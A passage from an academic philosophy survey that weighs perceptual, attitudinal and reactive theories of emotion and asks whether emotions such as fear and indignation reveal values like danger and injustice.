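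Helm explains this by saying that an emotion is a passive kind of assent. You assent actively when you make up your mind that the platform is safe, but when you are afraid, the danger impresses itself on you and you accept it without making up your mind. The stick only looks bent, and you don't accept that it is. The frightened visitor is irrational because she both accepts and rejects the danger, though she contradicts herself less directly than someone who makes two opposite judgments.

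The passivity of the visitor's assent probably doesn't explain how she can be irrational without contradicting herself. If her assent commits her to there being a danger, she is committed to a contradiction, even if she assented passively. If it doesn't, it is hard to see why she is irrational. Many ordinary beliefs are passive too. You can't help believing that it is raining when you are getting wet, but if you also judged that it was dry, you would be contradicting yourself.

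Perceptual theorists still need their own explanation of the irrationality. Brady suggests that it lies in wasted attention. Fear holds attention on its object, so the visitor keeps checking the glass although she is convinced that it is sound. Tappolet objects that this doesn't cover other emotions. If you feel slight disgust at a tiny bug in your salad while judging that it isn't disgusting, your attention may shift away from the bug, and it isn't clear that any attention is wasted. And if the bent-looking stick happened to hold your attention, that wouldn't make you irrational.

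Tappolet's own answer is that emotional dispositions are plastic. Upbringing, therapy or a new environment can change what a person fears, while the senses hardly change over a lifetime. Even rhesus monkeys, whose fear of snakes is supposedly innate, develop it only after seeing other monkeys afraid of them. According to Tappolet, when we call a recalcitrant fear irrational, we mean that something may be wrong with the system that produced it and that the person ought to try to improve that system. Saying this about vision would be pointless, because nobody can train away the Müller-Lyer illusion.

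But suppose a ten-week course of eye exercises could get rid of the illusion. People who hadn't taken it wouldn't be irrational for seeing the lines as unequal, even if you might advise them to enrol. So the ability to change a response doesn't explain why it is irrational, though it may be unfair to call a response irrational if the person couldn't change it. Tappolet's answer also implies that the emotion should change, but in her example of fear on a street at night, the person may need to revise the judgment instead.

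Helm is therefore right about the difference, which Tappolet hasn't explained. But it is a smaller problem for the theory than it first appears. On the parthood version, the irrationality can belong to another part of fear, such as the urge to get off the platform, although this won't help with emotions that involve no urge. A state can also be open to rational criticism and still show you something, as fear on the street at night might.

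### Moods, attachments and upbringing

Moods and attachments affect people's emotions much more than they affect what people see. You are less likely to be indignant at an offensive remark when you are in a serene mood. Deonna and Teroni give the example of Mark, whose pride that a little girl has won a prize makes sense once you learn that she is his niece. Tappolet replies that moods and expectations also affect what you see, because they affect what you attend to. That is true, but a bad mood can make an innocent remark seem insulting, although it doesn't make a blue poppy look red.

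Your emotions depend on what you care about, but this doesn't always distort them. Mark's pride is appropriate partly because the girl is his niece. Injustice doesn't depend on your attachments in this way, but caring about a child might still help you notice an injustice that other people overlook, much as good light helps you see. It is hard to defend the influence of a bad mood in either of these ways.

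Culture is a more difficult case. Kurth and colleagues imagine an American and a Peruvian who are served *cuy*, a Peruvian dish of cooked guinea pig that often comes with the head and limbs attached. The American is disgusted, and the Peruvian thinks it looks delicious. Tappolet believes that whether something is disgusting doesn't depend on how anyone responds to it, so on her view one of them must be wrong. To find out which, she would discount responses in bad conditions, such as just after brushing one's teeth. Kurth and colleagues reply that the diners could agree that neither of them is in bad conditions and still disagree about the dish. The American points to the grease and the charred feet, and the Peruvian says those make it rich and crisp. If two people disagree about the colour of a poppy, checking the light and their eyes will usually explain why, but no comparable check seems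 to be available for the *cuy*.

The critics are right that emotions vary from person to person far more than vision does. But this bears mainly on how reliable emotions are as a source of knowledge, rather than on whether they are perceptions, since someone with bad eyesight still sees.

### Turning attention inward

If you describe what it is like to see a field of blue poppies, you will probably describe the poppies. Philosophers call this the transparency of perceptual experience, meaning that when you attend to the experience, you find only the things it is an experience of. Emotions seem different, because you might describe your fear of a wolf by mentioning your pounding heart and frozen muscles and leave out the wolf. We also talk about seeing and fearing differently. You can say that you see the poppies and that you see their blueness, but you would say that you fear the wolf, not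 its fearsomeness.

Tappolet doubts that the contrast is this sharp. When you take off a pair of tinted glasses, your experience changes although the objects stay the same, so perception may not be perfectly transparent. And the best way to explain how disgusted you were by a rotting carcass is to describe the carcass and the worms. This shows that emotions direct attention outward. But describing the worms, which make the carcass disgusting, doesn't show that you were also aware of its disgustingness.

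Milona (2021), in *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, names Mikko Salmela as one of several philosophers who argue that having an emotion feels importantly different from perceiving something. Tappolet grants that fear, with its racing thoughts and narrowed attention, feels more complex than looking at poppies. But whether the feeling reveals a value matters much more than how complex it is.

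Dokic and Lemaire (2013), in *Are emotions perceptions of value?*, argue that emotions merely represent values, whereas the senses present properties to us. Snow can look cold to someone who has touched it, but sight presents only its whiteness and texture, and past experience adds the coldness. They think values get into emotions in the same way, through beliefs, habits and associations. If they are right, you don't learn from your fear of a dog that the dog is dangerous. In Tappolet's comparison, the fear is more like a red flag attached to information you got from somewhere else.

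Dokic and Lemaire consider the suggestion that fear presents fearsomeness the way sight presents colour. They treat colours as dispositions to cause certain experiences. If fear worked like that, it would present a dog only as something that tends to frighten people, and plenty of things frighten people without being worth fearing. Tappolet agrees that values aren't dispositions of this kind, but she points out that sight also presents shapes, which aren't dispositions to cause experiences either. So she thinks the argument defeats only the comparison with colour. Lemaire (2018) has since challenged her again to explain how an emotion could represent a value without concepts.

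The example of shape shows that experience can present properties that aren't dispositions, but not that danger is one of them. Scientists can explain how light carries information about a dog's shape to the eye. Nobody has a similar account of how information about the dog's danger reaches a feeling, except through information about its teeth and temper, which the cognitive base supplies. Until someone offers one, Dokic and Lemaire have the stronger position.

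### Is emotional content like visual content?

Whiting doubts that anyone could represent danger without concepts. He says that to be fearsome is to merit fear, so representing a thing as fearsome seems to require the concept of meriting. But representing a property doesn't require having every concept in its definition. Water is H₂O, for example, but you can see water without having any concepts from chemistry.

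Schroeter and colleagues raise a more serious doubt about whether emotions represent values at all. Tappolet's main evidence that they do is that an emotion is correct or incorrect depending on what its object is like. But salivating is a fitting response only when there is food, and salivation doesn't represent food. Tappolet could answer that we ask people to justify their fear but not their salivating. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on the why-questions that caused her trouble earlier.

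Schroeter and colleagues say we should treat a state as a representation only if doing so helps explain how the system works. They base this on the philosopher Tyler Burge's account of vision. When you tilt a plate, its image on your retina becomes an ellipse, but you still see a round plate. Burge argues that to explain this, we have to suppose the visual system constructs a model of the plate's real shape. By contrast, he thinks smell only registers the chemicals that reach the nose. An animal can find food by moving to where the smell is stronger, without representing anything about the food.

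Is fear more like vision or more like smell? It has some stability, since you stay afraid of a tiger as it turns sideways or goes behind a bush. But your eyes and memory keep track of the tiger, so the stability may come from the cognitive base. Schroeter and colleagues find nothing in the psychology of emotion that clearly plays the role of the visual system's model.

Even if emotions do represent something, it might not be a value. A frog will snap at small pellets as readily as at flies, so its visual system probably represents small, dark, moving things and not food. Similarly, anger might represent something superficial, such as a sneering tone, rather than offensiveness. In that case it couldn't justify the belief that a remark is offensive as directly as seeing a particular shade of red justifies the belief that an apple is red. Emotions may well be free of concepts, then, but so are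 smells and itches. Perceptual theorists have yet to show that emotions also have the kind of content that lets vision support beliefs about the world. (Schroeter and colleagues mention the attitudinal theory as an alternative.)

### Which differences matter

If everyone accepted Tappolet's offer to call emotions "quasi-perceptions", the missing organ, the complex feel of fear and your ability to turn your attention to your pounding heart would no longer matter as objections. The irrationality of recalcitrant fear would still need explaining, but it wouldn't rule out that fear makes us aware of danger. The influence of moods and culture would still be a reason for caution about what we learn from emotions.

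Changing the word wouldn't answer Whiting's claim that no value appears in the feeling. Nor would it help if values enter emotions from a person's beliefs, as Dokic and Lemaire think, or if the reasons you give for your anger already fully justify your belief. If any of these objections is right, indignation doesn't itself give you access to injustice. None is conclusive, but the last two are difficult to answer, and both begin from the fact that emotions have cognitive bases.

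Even then, emotions could be useful evidence. Schroeter and colleagues accept that emotions vary reliably with the evaluative facts under many normal conditions. If you had some reason to trust your indignation, you could treat it as a sign of injustice, as you treat a thermometer reading as a sign of fever. But you would then be much like Döring's friend who works out that a man's behaviour is probably amusing. You would have grounds to infer that the punishment was unjust without having seen its injustice.

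## Are emotions attitudes instead of perceptions?

An emotion gets its object from some other mental state, so critics of the perceptual theory ask what the emotion adds. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni think it adds a response. In *Emotions as Attitudes*, they argue that fear, anger and shame are different attitudes you can take towards a thing.

### The model of belief

The theory models emotions on belief. A belief is correct only if it is true, even though truth isn't part of its content. Adding truth to the content wouldn't explain this standard, because you can imagine that it is true that there are beers in the fridge without making a mistake if the fridge is empty.

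The connection with truth must therefore come from what believing is. According to *Emotions and Their Correctness Conditions* (Deonna and Teroni, 2022), someone who believes something uses it as a premise in deciding what to do, assents to it when the question comes up, and responds to evidence for and against it. If you want a beer, by contrast, you are motivated to get one, you look forward to it, and you stop wanting it once you have it. So a desire can go unsatisfied, but on the standard view it can't be incorrect.

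Deonna and Teroni think fear works the same way. When you fear a dog, the content of your fear is only the dog and whichever of its ordinary features you have noticed, such as its teeth. Your fear is correct only if the dog is dangerous, and this is because your attitude toward the dog is fear rather than, say, admiration.

### A body ready to act

This explains little unless we can say what the attitude of fear is. Deonna and Teroni say it is a felt readiness of the whole body to act towards something. In fear, you feel your body prepared to prevent the dog's impact on you, whether by running, keeping still or striking first. In anger, you feel prepared to retaliate, and in shame, to get out of sight. In sadness, your body feels weak because it can no longer interact with what you have lost.

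They agree with William James that emotional feeling is mainly bodily, but they deny that a frightened person's fear is about her body. They borrow an example from the psychologist Nico Frijda. When you point at something, what you feel is directed at that thing. If you turn your attention to the feeling itself, you notice only a stretched finger. Similarly, when a dog frightens you, your readiness to run is directed at the dog, but if you examine the feeling, you notice only muscle tension.

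One difficulty is that different emotions can lead to the same behaviour. A frightened man may attack, and an angry man may hold back so that he can catch his enemy off guard later. Deonna and Teroni reply that we have to look at how the episode unfolds. The frightened man attacks as a last resort to avoid a threat, whereas everything the angry man does, including waiting, is part of his hostility.

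They expect a moderate number of attitudes, each corresponding to a family of values, rather than a separate attitude for every emotion word. The attitude in anger explains its connection with offences in general, but something else, perhaps the concepts a person applies, explains the differences between the irritating, the outrageous and the unjust. So even if the theory is right, a hostile stance isn't enough to explain why indignation is correct only as a response to injustice.

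### The case against evaluative content

Deonna and Teroni consider it natural to think that fear, anger and joy are different attitudes, as believing, desiring and conjecturing are, and not one attitude with different contents, as two beliefs are. The perceptual theory treats all emotions as a single attitude, perceiving, and distinguishes them by the values they represent. Deonna and Teroni think philosophers accept this only because they want to keep the number of attitudes small.

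Milona replies that we could just as naturally compare the emotions with the different senses. Seeing and hearing are very different experiences, but they may be one attitude with different contents, since we see colours and hear sounds. Milona supports this with an argument from the philosopher Jeff Speaks. Suppose you see a brown dog and hear it bark. You experience a single dog as both brown and barking, and this experience is neither purely visual nor purely auditory. But an experience that represents the dog as brown and barking also represents it as brown and represents it as barking. Separate visual and auditory attitudes that represent the same things again therefore seem unnecessary.

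You could object that sight and hearing remain separate and that a third state connects them. But Deonna and Teroni's argument was about which view is the natural starting point, and Milona has shown that there is more than one. Perceptual theorists who use this reply have to say that emotions share an attitude with the senses. Milona suggests that this attitude is representing something as present. This can fit even sadness about losing a job, because the lack of fulfilling work is present although the dismissal is past. But critics such as Whiting deny that any value seems present in the feeling of an emotion, and the comparison with the senses doesn't answer their objection.

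Deonna and Teroni's second argument is that different emotions can have the same content. Sharon's aloofness makes Jennifer angry but amuses Franz, and they seem to be reacting to the same thing. Similarly, Maurice has heard Barbara's excellent joke a hundred times and no longer finds it amusing, though he still insists that it is very funny. It seems that his attitude has changed and the content hasn't.

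As Milona explains, Mauro Rossi and Christine Tappolet answer that the object of an emotion may be only part of its content. Jennifer and Franz both have emotions about Sharon's aloofness, but Jennifer may represent it as offensive and Franz as funny. Milona adds that if one person hears an ambulance and another sees it, their experiences overlap in content without being the same. If someone stops looking at a red car but still believes that it is red, nobody would infer that their earlier visual experience didn't represent the colour. Similarly, Maurice may once have represented the joke as funny both by being amused and by believing that it was funny, and now do so only by believing it.

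The third argument is that belief and desire seem to get their standards of correctness from the attitude, so Deonna and Teroni expect the same of emotions. Perceptual theorists can accept that the attitude contributes part of the standard. On Milona's view, fear is correct only if danger is really present. The attitude supplies the requirement that something be present, and the content specifies that it is danger.

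These replies show that the arguments don't refute the perceptual theory. In *What kind of evaluative states are emotions?*, Rossi and Tappolet (2018) similarly conclude that what they call the master argument for the attitudinal theory fails to establish that formal objects are absent from the content of emotions. But none of this shows that formal objects are part of that content.

### Can an attitude set an evaluative standard?

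Rossi and Tappolet, Dokic and Lemaire, and the philosopher Brian Ballard also doubt that an attitude alone could make an emotion correct only when its object has a certain value. No attitude could make a state correct only if the temperature is 32°C unless the state also represented the temperature, and it's unclear why danger would be different. A readiness to run or retaliate also looks like a motive, which people can act on or not, but which isn't correct or incorrect.

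Deonna and Teroni reply by asking what belief would be like if it were equally brute. If a state came over you, ignored all evidence, and led you to treat something as settled, there would be no reason to call the state incorrect if the thing turned out to be false. Belief has truth as its standard partly because it responds to evidence of truth. Likewise, mere hostility doesn't amount to treating a remark as an offence, but anger is more than hostility because it responds to evidence that the remark was offensive. If you learn that the speaker was talking about someone else, you will usually calm down.

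This is partly an empirical claim, and Deonna and Teroni accept that it could turn out to be false. If only strategic considerations triggered the hostile attitude in some cultures, and only moral ones did in others, the attitude would be too variable to have offensiveness as its standard. They think psychological research, including work on how injustice elicits emotions, supports their claim.

Rossi and Tappolet object that evidence bears on whether an emotion is justified, which is different from whether it is correct. Deonna and Teroni have a good answer. They claim that responding to evidence of offence is part of what gives anger its standard of correctness. This doesn't imply that anger is correct whenever the evidence supports it, because anger can fail to meet that standard when all the evidence is misleading. The same is true of belief.

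But responding to evidence isn't enough to give a state a standard of correctness. People decide whether to take an umbrella based on evidence about the weather. Carrying one on a dry day may be pointless, but it isn't incorrect in the way that believing it will rain is. So there must be more to treating a remark as an offence than being hostile when there are signs of one. If the extra element is that the remark strikes you as offensive, this is the perceptual theory again. Deonna and Teroni could reply that belief raises the same problem, and few people conclude that beliefs represent their own truth. Their theory could then survive the objection, but they still haven't explained what makes a readiness to retaliate correct only in response to offences.

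Their answer does help with two of the differences between emotions and perceptions. Seeing something isn't based on evidence, but anger is, so it makes sense to ask why someone is angry. It also makes sense to call fear on the glass platform irrational, because it persists despite the evidence. Such fear doesn't refute the theory if fear typically responds to evidence, since Deonna and Teroni say that an attitude's standard depends on its typical profile.

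Some philosophers who think emotions are attitudes give up the comparison with belief. Pál-Wallin, in *Affective Engagement*, argues that emotions express a person's cares and commitments, and that whether an emotion is fitting depends on that person's whole evaluative outlook. This is plausible for pride in a niece's prize but less so for indignation, since punishing the toddler is no less unjust if the onlooker doesn't care about children.

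### Do emotions need the body?

Other objections target the claim about bodily readiness. Smith (2014), in *Are Emotions Embodied Evaluative Attitudes?*, challenges the idea that emotions are a form of bodily awareness. Mitchell, in *The Bodily-Attitudinal Theory of Emotion*, develops the challenge with the example of Fred, who is paralysed from the neck down and is moved by a magnificent view of the Alps. On Deonna and Teroni's account, to admire the view is to feel your body opening up to explore it, which Fred apparently can't feel. Mitchell adds that people with severe spinal cord injuries can have rich emotional lives.

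Fred can still move his eyes and face, and his heart may beat faster. Mitchell grants this but doubts that these changes amount to the particular bodily feeling that is supposed to make Fred's state admiration rather than, say, curiosity. Deonna and Teroni could add readiness to direct one's attention to their theory, since Fred can attend to the Alps. They already mention this extension, and their 2022 paper describes emotions largely in terms of attention. Adding it seems the right response, but it makes the theory less bodily.

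Mitchell also asks how we are aware of the body when we feel an emotion. Deonna and Teroni say that the body isn't an object of the emotion. We might then be aware of it in the background, as you might be faintly aware of a chair arm against your side while you write, but that seems too faint to be the central feeling in fear. Comparing an emotion with the feeling of preparing to jump a fence isn't enough either, because you can prepare to jump without any emotion.

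Mitchell then suggests that readiness to act may show up in how things appear. If Sally is disgusted by Bill at a party and Gill admires him, Bill seems to Sally to call for withdrawal and to Gill to call for approach. Any feeling of bodily readiness might be an effect of this, or something they notice only when they attend to themselves. If so, their emotions differ in content, contrary to what Deonna and Teroni say. It is hard to tell by introspection whether Bill seems to call for withdrawal or Sally just feels ready to withdraw. But Deonna and Teroni's theory needs the second description, and Mitchell is right that they haven't ruled out the first.

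### Emotions as directions

Kauppinen (2024), in *How Emotions Grasp Value*, keeps the link between emotion and action without making bodily feeling essential. He takes his model from the Stoics, who held that even a sage will turn pale at a sudden crash but can refuse to assent to the impression that there is something to fear. Kauppinen thinks such impressions resemble instructions. If a loose gorilla is coming towards you, your fear directs you to get away to protect yourself, and to treat the gorilla's strength and apparent intentions as a "presumptively decisive reason" to do so, meaning one you should act on unless there are weighty considerations against it.

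If you take the fear at face value, you will be motivated to leave and will believe that you have a reason to, which Kauppinen thinks is the same as believing that the gorilla is dangerous. If you don't, you may feel the fear without accepting that you have a reason to leave, although fear can also move people without their assent. He also thinks people can have emotions without being motivated to act. For example, you can be angry when you read about slavery in eighteenth-century Haiti, even though you can't do anything to the enslavers and have no motive to try.

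On this account, an emotion is fitting if its object really gives you a presumptively decisive reason to do what the emotion directs you to do. So indignation at an oppressive regime is fitting even if protesting would do you too much harm, because the harm outweighs your reason to protest but doesn't remove it. Deonna and Teroni need to say something similar about readiness to retaliate, since retaliation is often a bad idea even when someone has offended you. Kauppinen reports that, in response to criticism by Rossi and Tappolet, Deonna and Teroni now say hostility need only be "pro tanto" fitting, or fitting as far as it goes. He objects that actions aren't fitting or unfitting; we just have reasons for and against them.

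Talk of reasons seems clearer here, and Kauppinen can also explain why fear prepares the body to move, since escaping usually requires it. His account works less well for emotions that don't call for a particular action. He says that grief directs us to dwell on what we have lost, but it is harder to say what amusement directs us to do. He also allows that animals may have emotions that don't involve reasons, so a sparrow's fear of a cat would be simpler than human fear.

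Kauppinen thinks emotions mainly give us a fuller grasp of values, and he doubts that they justify beliefs about value. In Victor Hugo's *Les misérables*, the former convict Jean Valjean steals an orphan boy's only coin. He knows at once that this is wrong, but the wrongness becomes clear to him only when guilt torments him that night. Kauppinen says that Jean now grasps what he already knew. So in this example, guilt isn't how Jean learns that he has done wrong.

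### If emotions are responses

Döring holds that indignation can be your first awareness of an injustice. If indignation instead responds to evidence of injustice, you must already have that evidence in some form when you become indignant. Deonna and Teroni accept that this requires some prior representation of value, and they consider several accounts of what it might be. The most modest account requires only that you be aware of the ordinary facts that make the punishment unjust.

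If Deonna and Teroni are right, indignation could still help to justify your belief that the punishment is unjust, but only by passing on support from the evidence it responds to. A calm onlooker could therefore have all the evidence of injustice that an indignant one has. Mitchell has defended a different view elsewhere, on which an emotion can both respond to a value and represent it, so emotions may reveal values even if they are responses.

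The response might not have to be felt either. Deonna and Teroni believe that emotions are felt, but note that someone could accept their general framework and define emotional attitudes by their function. Humbert-Droz (2023) describes a version of this by the philosopher Samuel Lepine, in which an attitude's function determines the condition its content has to meet. A system without feelings might then have something like indignation. Even if it didn't, it might lack only the response, provided it could detect the evidence of injustice in another way.

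## If emotions respond to values, what detects the values?

If your indignation is a response to the injustice of the toddler's punishment, it seems that you must have noticed the injustice before you became indignant, just as you must hear a question before you can answer it. Massin (2021) develops this idea in *The reactive theory of emotions*, claiming that to fear a tiger is to take an attitude of fear towards it in reaction to its apparent danger.

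If Massin is right, we do not access value through emotions. Something else would already have revealed an injustice to you before you felt indignant about it. Value-receptivity is the capacity to have a thing's value appear to you. Perceptual theorists think that emotion is a form of it, while Massin thinks that it comes before emotion and that a person can exercise it and stay calm.

### Massin's argument from reasons

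Massin agrees with Deonna and Teroni that emotions are attitudes and typically don't represent values. He also agrees with Tappolet that whenever you fear a tiger, it appears dangerous to you. But he thinks this appearance is a separate state from the fear. The appearance can begin before the fear and outlast it, though the fear can't exist without the appearance.

The appearance can also occur without emotion. On a gloomy day you might notice how beautiful a piece of music is but be unmoved. Massin quotes Adolf Reinach, an early phenomenologist, who wrote that two men can feel the meanness of an action equally clearly and have entirely different emotional reactions to it.

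Massin's main argument starts from the claim that your reason for fearing the tiger is that it is dangerous. Tappolet can't accept this, because on her view fearing the tiger just is experiencing it as dangerous, and a state can't be its own reason. Deonna and Teroni can't accept it either if you have no access to the danger before you are afraid. So both theories have to say that your reason is something non-evaluative, such as the tiger's sharp teeth.

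Massin has two objections to that. The first is that sharp teeth aren't enough to make an animal dangerous. A lion must also be loose, aggressive, close to you, and not about to die of a heart attack. Nobody is aware of all the relevant facts, so if those facts were our reasons for fear, hardly any fear would be justified. But this sets too high a standard for reasons. If you see that the street is wet, you can be justified in believing that it rained, even though you haven't ruled out a burst pipe.

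Massin also objects that it would be very odd to say you are angry because someone stole your bike, and then add that there was nothing wrong with stealing it. He infers that the wrong justified your anger all along. But it would be just as odd to say you believe it rained because the street is wet, and then add that a wet street is no sign of rain. That doesn't show that your reason for the belief was a further thought about wet streets being a sign of rain. If every reason had to include the thought that it was a good reason, nobody could finish giving one. So the oddness shows that you can't stand by your anger while denying the wrong, but it doesn't show that you detected the wrong before you got angry.

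Deonna and Teroni's own reply is that, in the right circumstances, a dog's big teeth and impulsive behaviour constitute its danger, so being aware of them is being aware of an instance of danger. Massin answers that if the danger is distinct from the teeth and behaviour, your reason for fear is still non-evaluative. If it is identical to them, he says, the attitudinal theory becomes a version of his own. This second conclusion does not follow, because Massin's theory requires the dog to *appear* dangerous, and you could be aware of the facts that make it dangerous without its appearing so.

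Massin's argument therefore doesn't refute the other theories. Deonna and Teroni have also moved closer to him by accepting that emotions depend on some prior representation of value. The three still disagree about how much that representation involves.

### Why something has to come first

The state that detects an injustice can't be a response to injustice you have already detected, because you would then need an earlier state to detect it, and another before that. Some state has to get you from the ordinary facts of a scene to its value without relying on an earlier evaluation. Perceptual theorists say this state is the emotion. Anyone who disagrees has to find another state that can do this, and there should be some evidence that people have it.

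Evaluative judgment is the most familiar candidate. You recognise a remark as offensive, and then you get angry. Deonna and Teroni call this the conceptual model and think it is true of many human emotions. Such judgments are easy to find in experience, since people often conclude that they have been wronged and get angry only later. But infants and animals pose the same problem for this model as for the judgment theory of emotions.

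Appealing to value judgments also does little to stop the regress, because people make judgments for reasons. You might judge that a remark was offensive because it was contemptuous, but then you had to detect the contempt. If your judgment rests only on ordinary facts, such as the speaker's words and tone, we need an explanation of why your anger couldn't rest on them directly.

Massin allows an emotion to react to a belief, a memory, an expectation or even an imagining, as well as a judgment. You can enjoy a melody you are only imagining, for example. This makes it easy to find something evaluative that comes before most emotions. But it doesn't explain how anyone came to detect value in the first place, so Massin also accepts that people can perceive or feel values without concepts.

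### Feeling a value before having an emotion

Max Scheler, writing in the 1910s, thought that some feelings have values as their proper objects. He called this kind of feeling *wertnehmen*, modelled on *wahrnehmen*, the German for "to perceive", and his translators render it as "value-ception". Drummond explains in *The Intentional Structure of Emotions* that Scheler even held that you can grasp a thing's value before you grasp the features that give it that value. A man may strike you as repugnant, or a room as friendly, although you can't say why.

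Drummond replies by imagining that a stranger walks into a reception and you dislike him at once. When a friend of his presses you, you find that your reasons are his ascot and his haughty way of surveying the room. Drummond infers that you were dimly aware of these features from the start. He concludes that awareness of ordinary features comes first logically, even if not in time. He thinks perception and feeling are aspects of a single experience, so you don't first perceive the stranger neutrally and then add a feeling.

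The example also raises a problem that Drummond doesn't mention. If your friend can ask you to justify your dislike, the dislike seems to be a response to the stranger's manner. It would then be the same sort of state as an emotion, rather than something that comes before one.

Scheler's successors face a similar problem. Kevin Mulligan helped revive the reactive theory, and Deonna and Teroni connect his work with what they call the common look model. On this model, all offensive things share a "look" that makes you aware of their offensiveness. It is hard to believe this look is sensory, since someone treading on your foot and someone reading your emails don't look or sound alike. The look could be non-sensory, but Deonna and Teroni don't find this especially promising. The model does avoid the regress, because a look isn't something you have for a reason.

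It is hard to find a clear example of a feeling that detects value but is not itself an emotion. Drummond describes feeling vaguely distressed while walking through dark streets in a strange city, and then becoming afraid when you notice someone following you. He classifies the distress as a feeling about value and not yet an emotion. But he also says that such feelings blend easily into emotions, and a perceptual theorist could call the distress mild fear. In cases where there is clearly no emotion, such as noticing the beauty of the music on a gloomy day, it is hard to tell a calm feeling of beauty from a judgment that the music is beautiful. The same doubt applies to Reinach's example of the two men.

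Mitchell (2019) argues in *Pre-Emotional Value Awareness and the Content-Priority View* that the main reasons for believing in a prior grasp of value require it to be a conscious state of the person, and that every existing account of this state is problematic. In *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, Mitchell makes the stronger claim that treating emotions as reactions to earlier evaluations is a misunderstanding of how evaluation belongs to emotional experience. Massin admits that he hasn't addressed the difficulty of supporting a prior grasp of value, but he is so confident that our reasons for emotions are evaluative that he takes this as evidence that the grasp exists. His argument for evaluative reasons is inconclusive, so it can't establish that we have such a grasp.

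### The colleague who stands too close

Jean Moritz Müller defended the idea of a prior grasp of value against Mitchell in *In Defence of the Content-Priority View of Emotion* (2021). He has also given a detailed account of a related state, the impression of a reason to act.

Müller, in *Perceptualism and the epistemology of normative reasons*, starts from impressions, the ways things appear to us in perception. One example is the unequal look of the Müller-Lyer lines, which is different from simply believing that they are unequal. Impressions come to you unbidden, vary in clarity, and incline you to take them at face value. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy had proposed that emotions are impressions in which a situation seems to call for an action. Müller objects that impressions, unlike emotions, are not responses. You can respond to an insult with indignation or to a statement with disbelief,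 but you can't respond to anything with an impression. And if someone asks why you see a tree, they can't be asking you to justify seeing it.

Müller considers an apparent exception. If you demand to know why a police officer saw a man's behaviour as calling for violence, you are asking for a justification. Müller says that "seeing as" is ambiguous here. It can mean the act of construing the behaviour in a certain way, for which the officer may have good or bad reasons, or the resulting impression, for which he can't have any.

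Müller's own proposal is that we detect values by experiencing demands. If a colleague stands too close while talking to you, you feel pushed away, and she strikes you as someone to back away from. The demand gets stronger as she comes closer. Müller thinks you construe her position in terms of your concern to keep a comfortable distance, and feel the mismatch between the two as tension. The account resembles Roberts's theory that emotions are concern-based construals, but for Müller this construal isn't an emotion. The impression of a demand can be wrong, as when a plastic cake seems to call for eating though it has none of the properties that would satisfy your taste. It also doesn't have to be sensory, since an invalid step in your own reasoning may seem to call for correction if you care about reasoning well.

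This is easier to recognise in experience than Scheler's value-feeling. When someone stands too close, people step back without thinking about it, often before they are annoyed or afraid. It also seems to stop the regress, because nobody needs a reason for an impression. But the police officer can be at fault for how he construes the man's behaviour, and if his only defence were that he had already noticed the danger, the regress would start again. Müller's best answer is that construing draws on concerns, and that a concern such as wanting to keep your distance isn't a prior evaluation of your colleague.

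That answer limits what the account can explain about morality. Müller confines his argument to reasons that come from a person's own concerns, and leaves open whether there are others. If you care about children, the punishment of the toddler may clash with your concern and seem to call for you to step in. But the punishment would be unjust even if you didn't care. Müller also distinguishes grasping that a policy is unjust from grasping that it calls for protest. So he may have explained how people sense that a situation calls for them to act, but not how they detect injustice.

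### Responding to the facts directly

On what Deonna and Teroni call the simple model, to get angry at an offence you need only be aware of the ordinary facts that make it offensive. If you notice that someone has deliberately trodden on your foot, you have noticed what, in the circumstances, makes up an offence. You don't need a concept of offence or a special feeling of it. The model stops the regress because noticing these facts requires no evaluation. It also avoids claims about experience that are hard to confirm.

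The model has to explain why your anger counts as a reaction to the offence, and not just to the pressure on your foot. Deonna and Teroni suggest it may be enough if the anger depends on the offence, so that you get angry when there is one and not otherwise. Some of these connections might be innate and others come from upbringing or habit.

Mitchell objects that people usually understand their own emotions. You know that you are angry because of what you take to be an offence, and the simple model seems to leave this out. Deonna and Teroni answer that knowing a remark is offensive doesn't make your anger intelligible to you unless you also have some idea why it is offensive, and the reason is an ordinary fact, perhaps that the remark alluded to something in your past. They admit that grasping offensiveness adds an understanding of what very different offences have in common, but they think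 people might acquire that understanding gradually, by getting angry at one offence after another.

The simple model makes the fewest assumptions of these accounts. On this model, nothing in your awareness needs to connect someone treading on your foot with someone opening your emails until both make you angry. Your anger might then be the first conscious state in which you treat them as the same kind of thing. Emotions could therefore have a basic role in how people come to recognise values, even if they only respond to values and don't represent them.

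### Tappolet's receptive theory

In 2023 Tappolet proposed a new version of her view, the receptive theory. Unlike Massin's similarly named reactive theory, it holds that the emotion itself registers the value. She now compares emotions to representations of magnitudes, such as distance, instead of to seeing colours. A representation of distance depends on other information about the scene and doesn't come straight from the senses. If fear is like this, the fact that you have to see or hear a tiger before you can fear it is not a problem for her theory.

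In *Replies*, Tappolet (2024) uses the comparison to argue again that emotions represent values without concepts. An analogue representation shares structure with what it represents, as the turning of a watch's hand does with the passing of time. She borrows an argument from the philosopher Jacob Beck about how pigeons represent numbers. Pigeons can tell that 38 pecks are fewer than 47, and that 40 are fewer than 50, but not that 38 are fewer than 40. If they were using concepts, they should be able to recombine the parts of these thoughts, as anyone who can think that crows are black and swans are white can think that crows are white. Beck concludes that analogue representations are non-conceptual. Tappolet thinks emotions are analogue too, because their intensity varies with how much of a value a thing has.

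The comparison with distance is an improvement because it shows that a state can represent something new even though it depends on earlier information, which critics of the perceptual theory tended to doubt. The argument from pigeons applies less well to emotions. Beck could point to a measurable pattern of errors, while Tappolet appeals only to the link between intensity and value. But salivation might also increase with the amount of food without representing that amount. The comparison with distance also does not explain how information about a tiger's teeth becomes a representation of danger.

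In Tappolet's theory, the regress stops at the emotion. She adds that an emotion is justified by default, unless you have grounds to think it is based on a bad reason. This fits how immediately people trust their fear, but it is a substantial assumption, and someone who holds that a feeling of value precedes the emotion could make the same assumption about that feeling.

### Which accounts need feeling?

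Scheler's account makes feeling essential, because he holds that we become aware of values only through feeling. Müller's account also makes feeling essential, at least as he presents it, since he defines an impression by how things seem to the person who has it. Müller's account also requires that the person have concerns.

Tappolet's new argument doesn't depend on feeling. A representation is analogue because of its format, and an analogue watch represents time without feeling anything. If the intensity of fear represents the degree of danger, something has to vary in strength, but the argument gives no reason to think it has to be felt.

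A person can judge that a remark is offensive without feeling anything at the time, though they may have needed feelings to learn the concept. On the simple model, they can also notice the facts that make up an offence without feeling anything, even if they then feel anger. Massin's theory leaves open whether detecting a value requires feeling, because he lets emotions react to calm beliefs as well as to felt values.

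## Does what an emotion says about value depend on how it feels?

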